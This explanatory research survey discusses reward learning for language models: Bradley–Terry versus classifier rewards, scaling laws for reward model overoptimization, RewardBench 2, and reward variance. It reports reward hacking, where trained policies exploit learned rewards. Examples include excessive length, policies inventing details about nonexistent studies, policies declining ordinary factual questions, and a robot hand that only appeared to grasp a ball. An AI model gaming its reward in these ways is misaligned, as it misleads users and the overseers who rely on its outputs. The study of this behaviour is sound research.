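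Sun and colleagues also show how little evidence reward learning has about any single response. A public arena that ranks chatbots had compared 130 models 1.7 million times, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward learning, a response typically appears in one comparison, which is far too few to estimate its score separately, so the program has to learn a function that scores responses by their features. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted this way approaches the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward is smooth enough and there are enough comparisons.

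But they argue that developers don't need this much. A program that keeps the best of 500 responses makes the same choice whether the top three score 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 1,000, so a learned reward only has to put the responses in the right order. Their alternative ignores the pairing and labels each response as a winner or a loser. It then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the response and its prompt, and uses the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward.

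They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two sets of prompts. Existing reward models supplied the labels and scored the responses that each learned reward picked out of 500. The classifiers usually did better. With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley–Terry did better only when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

The experimenters generated the wrong labels with the logistic rule, so Bradley–Terry was the correct model of the data, yet it usually performed worse. The experiments show that another method can learn a better ranking from noisy labels, but they give no evidence about whether people follow the logistic rule.

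Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better learned rewards, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. A reward model can always make such a comparison because it gives every response a number, but a person might not know whether a fairly good poem is better than fairly good tax advice.

Best-of-n sampling only needs the scores to be in the right order, but reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on their size. In the example with two responses and λ = 1, widening the gap between the scores from 1 to 3 keeps the order but changes the ratio from 2.7 to 20.

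### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring how a policy's true quality changes during training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human comparisons. Its output, the *gold reward*, serves as the true reward, as the game score did in the Atari experiments.

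The experiment had three steps:

1. The gold reward compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 were for testing.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons.
3. The researchers optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each learned reward and tracked its gold score.

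The learned reward kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimization*. They fitted a curve for each method, using the square root of the divergence, d = √KL, as the measure of distance from the starting policy:

- **Best-of-n:** gold gain = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold gain = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they fade. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data.

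For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and generating more responses past that point makes the chosen one worse on average. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 responses. The gold gain is then 0.83 with 10 responses, 1.00 at the peak, 0.95 with 1,000 responses and 0.66 with 60,000.

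For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 responses, then found that its predictions held for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

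Larger reward models had a smaller β and generally led to better gold scores. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A larger policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

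Reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the same divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under both methods. Adding a divergence penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

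### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the learned reward can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the learned reward, but not why it falls. Suppose the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 above average under the learned reward then has, on average, a gold score 1 above average. The other half of the apparent gain is noise, but choosing a response with a higher learned reward still raises the expected gold score.

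Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training comparisons. If longer responses are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimization then produces responses so long that this is no longer true. The robot arm in Reacher failed in the same way, by spinning much faster than any arm in its training data.

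One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest learned reward was "A sponge", with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a response about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts.

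### The same design in later experiments

Researchers have since found the same pattern with other training methods, including *direct alignment* methods such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward and fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these methods' results. The curve had half the error of a quadratic one.

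In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which list what a good response should contain. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240 and then declined, while the training score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The true reward doesn't always fall, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is wrong by the same amount for every response. This reward still ranks the responses correctly, so best-of-n never makes the result worse. The paper also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the learned reward's errors relate to the behaviour that optimization favours.

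In reinforcement learning experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the gold score levelled off instead of falling. They averaged two gold rewards of 8 billion parameters each and trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps. To measure the wasted gain, they calculated:

1 − (gain in gold score / gain in learned reward)

If the learned reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1, the ratio of the gold score's rise to the learned reward's is 0.5. This ratio was between 0.41 and 0.66 at the end of training across four combinations of policy and reward model. The researchers attribute the plateau to the divergence penalty, which limits how far the policy can move. With a looser penalty, the gold score fell slightly from its peak, by 0.067 standard deviations. These results are compatible with the 2022 finding, because a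 penalty that works like early stopping can hold a policy near its peak gold score.

A policy's behaviour can change a lot while its gold score stays level. Wang and colleagues trained policies on two learned rewards, one built from a Qwen language model and the other from a Llama model, that were each 79.8 per cent accurate on held-out pairs. They then asked the policies about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Policies trained on the Qwen reward invented details 97 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 83 to 95 per cent before training. Those trained on the Llama reward did so only 17 to 30 per cent of the time, but they also left 67 to 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

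Several groups have tried to prevent the fall in gold score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters and a small learned one. Standard reinforcement learning overoptimized the learned reward, while the paper's method kept raising both the learned and gold scores. However, in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard method that prepares for errors in the learned reward reached a lower peak gold score than training without that method.

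Another remedy is to refit the reward during training, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model in each, should add β · d · ln k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, but a third would add only 0.41βd. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization tended to shrink over successive rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the performance gains also diminished.

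### How much the number of comparisons matters

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as a choice among random draws. Suppose the gold scores of possible responses follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy has no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, the gold gain is at most:

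σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the maximum divergence allowed for the policy. Increasing K beyond about ln(pM) doesn't raise the limit and risks overoptimization. The limit grows very slowly with the amount of data. If a thousand times as many comparisons raise 2pM from 1,000 to 1 million, the limit rises by only 41 per cent.

The researchers tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each learned reward, they varied n up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest average gold score. A linear fit in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks when the labels had no noise, and about 95 to 96 per cent when the labels were sampled from the gold reward using the logistic rule, which changed a third of them.

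The slow growth is well supported, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest reward model, a line in ln M fitted just as well, and slightly better with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy without training any, so the rule still needs testing with reinforcement learning.

### What a gold reward leaves out

The gold reward supplies the preferences and also scores the result, as the benchmark's reward did in the experiments with synthetic oracles. Its labels fit the assumed model by construction. In the 2022 experiment, every response had one fixed score and the higher score always won, so the labels contained no cycles, rater disagreements or mistakes. The noisy labels in Aouad and colleagues' experiment followed the logistic rule exactly. Such experiments can show what happens when a learned reward differs from the reward that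 generated the labels, but not what happens when no single reward generated them.

People can also prefer a response that only looks good. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand trained on human feedback that only appeared to grasp a ball. They say this gap between people's answers and what people want is a second source of overoptimization, and their experiment leaves it out.

The gold reward also has errors. If it shares an error with the learned reward, the policy can exploit it while both scores rise. The two gold rewards used by Wang and colleagues had a correlation of 0.925, but both came from the same developer, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The researchers therefore also used two judge models from an unrelated family, which agreed with the gold reward on about 86 per cent of pairs.

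### Benchmarks with verified answers

Benchmarks can test a reward model without a gold reward by checking whether it scores responses higher when people or programs have already marked them as better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model scores one correct response and three incorrect ones, and gets credit if the correct one scores highest, so random guessing would earn 25 per cent on these prompts.

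The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. A sixth category contains prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score red and green about equally, and both well above any wrong answer.

Programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, people checked every mathematics item, and two language models had to agree on factual accuracy. The best reward model averaged 84.1 per cent but scored only 66.3 per cent on precise instructions.

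These labels mostly record correctness rather than preference. Malik and colleagues chose them because human preferences are subjective. An earlier benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (2024), tests correctness in one part and agreement with human preferences in another. The second part is closer to the original question of what people prefer, but it can't distinguish a fault in the reward model from disagreement among people.

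Malik and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts its results in use. For best-of-n, they had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other tasks. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) had reported a similar link on coding and mathematics with its own benchmark. But choosing among 16 responses is light optimization, with a divergence of only 1.8 nats, compared with up to 10 in the 2022 experiment. A reward model that does well here might still fail under heavier optimization.

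The researchers used reinforcement learning to train policies on 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 across nine tasks, and a version trained by a direct alignment method averaged 60.3. Very low benchmark scores for reward models predicted poor policies. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies with similar averages, close to 60.3, as long as the reward models came from the same model family as the policy and had learned from similar prompts.

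When the reward model and the policy had different origins, results dropped sharply, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models. Malik and colleagues found that scores on other benchmarks were also only weakly related to results from reinforcement learning. They reported each policy at its best point during training, so their results don't show how much it would have declined with further training. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's family, instead of using the finished reward model.

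### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be poor to train on. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to low *reward variance*, which means that the scores differ little among the responses the policy is likely to give.

Suppose a policy nearly always gives one of three responses. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the responses correctly, so both are perfect for best-of-n. But policy gradient algorithms make a response more likely in proportion to how far its score is above the average, so each update with the second reward model changes the policy very little.

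Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times longer. Doubling every score would quadruple the variance, so they put all the rewards on a common scale in their experiments.

In the main experiment, the policy had 2.8 billion parameters and an existing reward model served as the true reward. Five reward models learned from its labels, with different shares of the comparisons using the policy's own responses. The researchers made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. The table gives each reward's variance and its accuracy on two kinds of response:

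| Reward | Variance | Accuracy, policy's own responses | Accuracy, other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

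Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

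These correlations come from only a few rewards, including one designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship between accuracy and the increase can change with the choice of reward models. Their proof supports the narrower conclusion that accuracy alone isn't enough.

For the first two passes, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. Some learned rewards in the 2017 robot experiments had also beaten the true reward. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner for models trained on the learned rewards, and sometimes fell. A less accurate reward can therefore be the worse choice for a long run even when it is better for a short one.

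Variance also depends on the policy, because different policies give different responses. Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between language models. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's origin mattered. Of the four reward models, the one that scored lowest on the original RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it gained the most learned reward, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.
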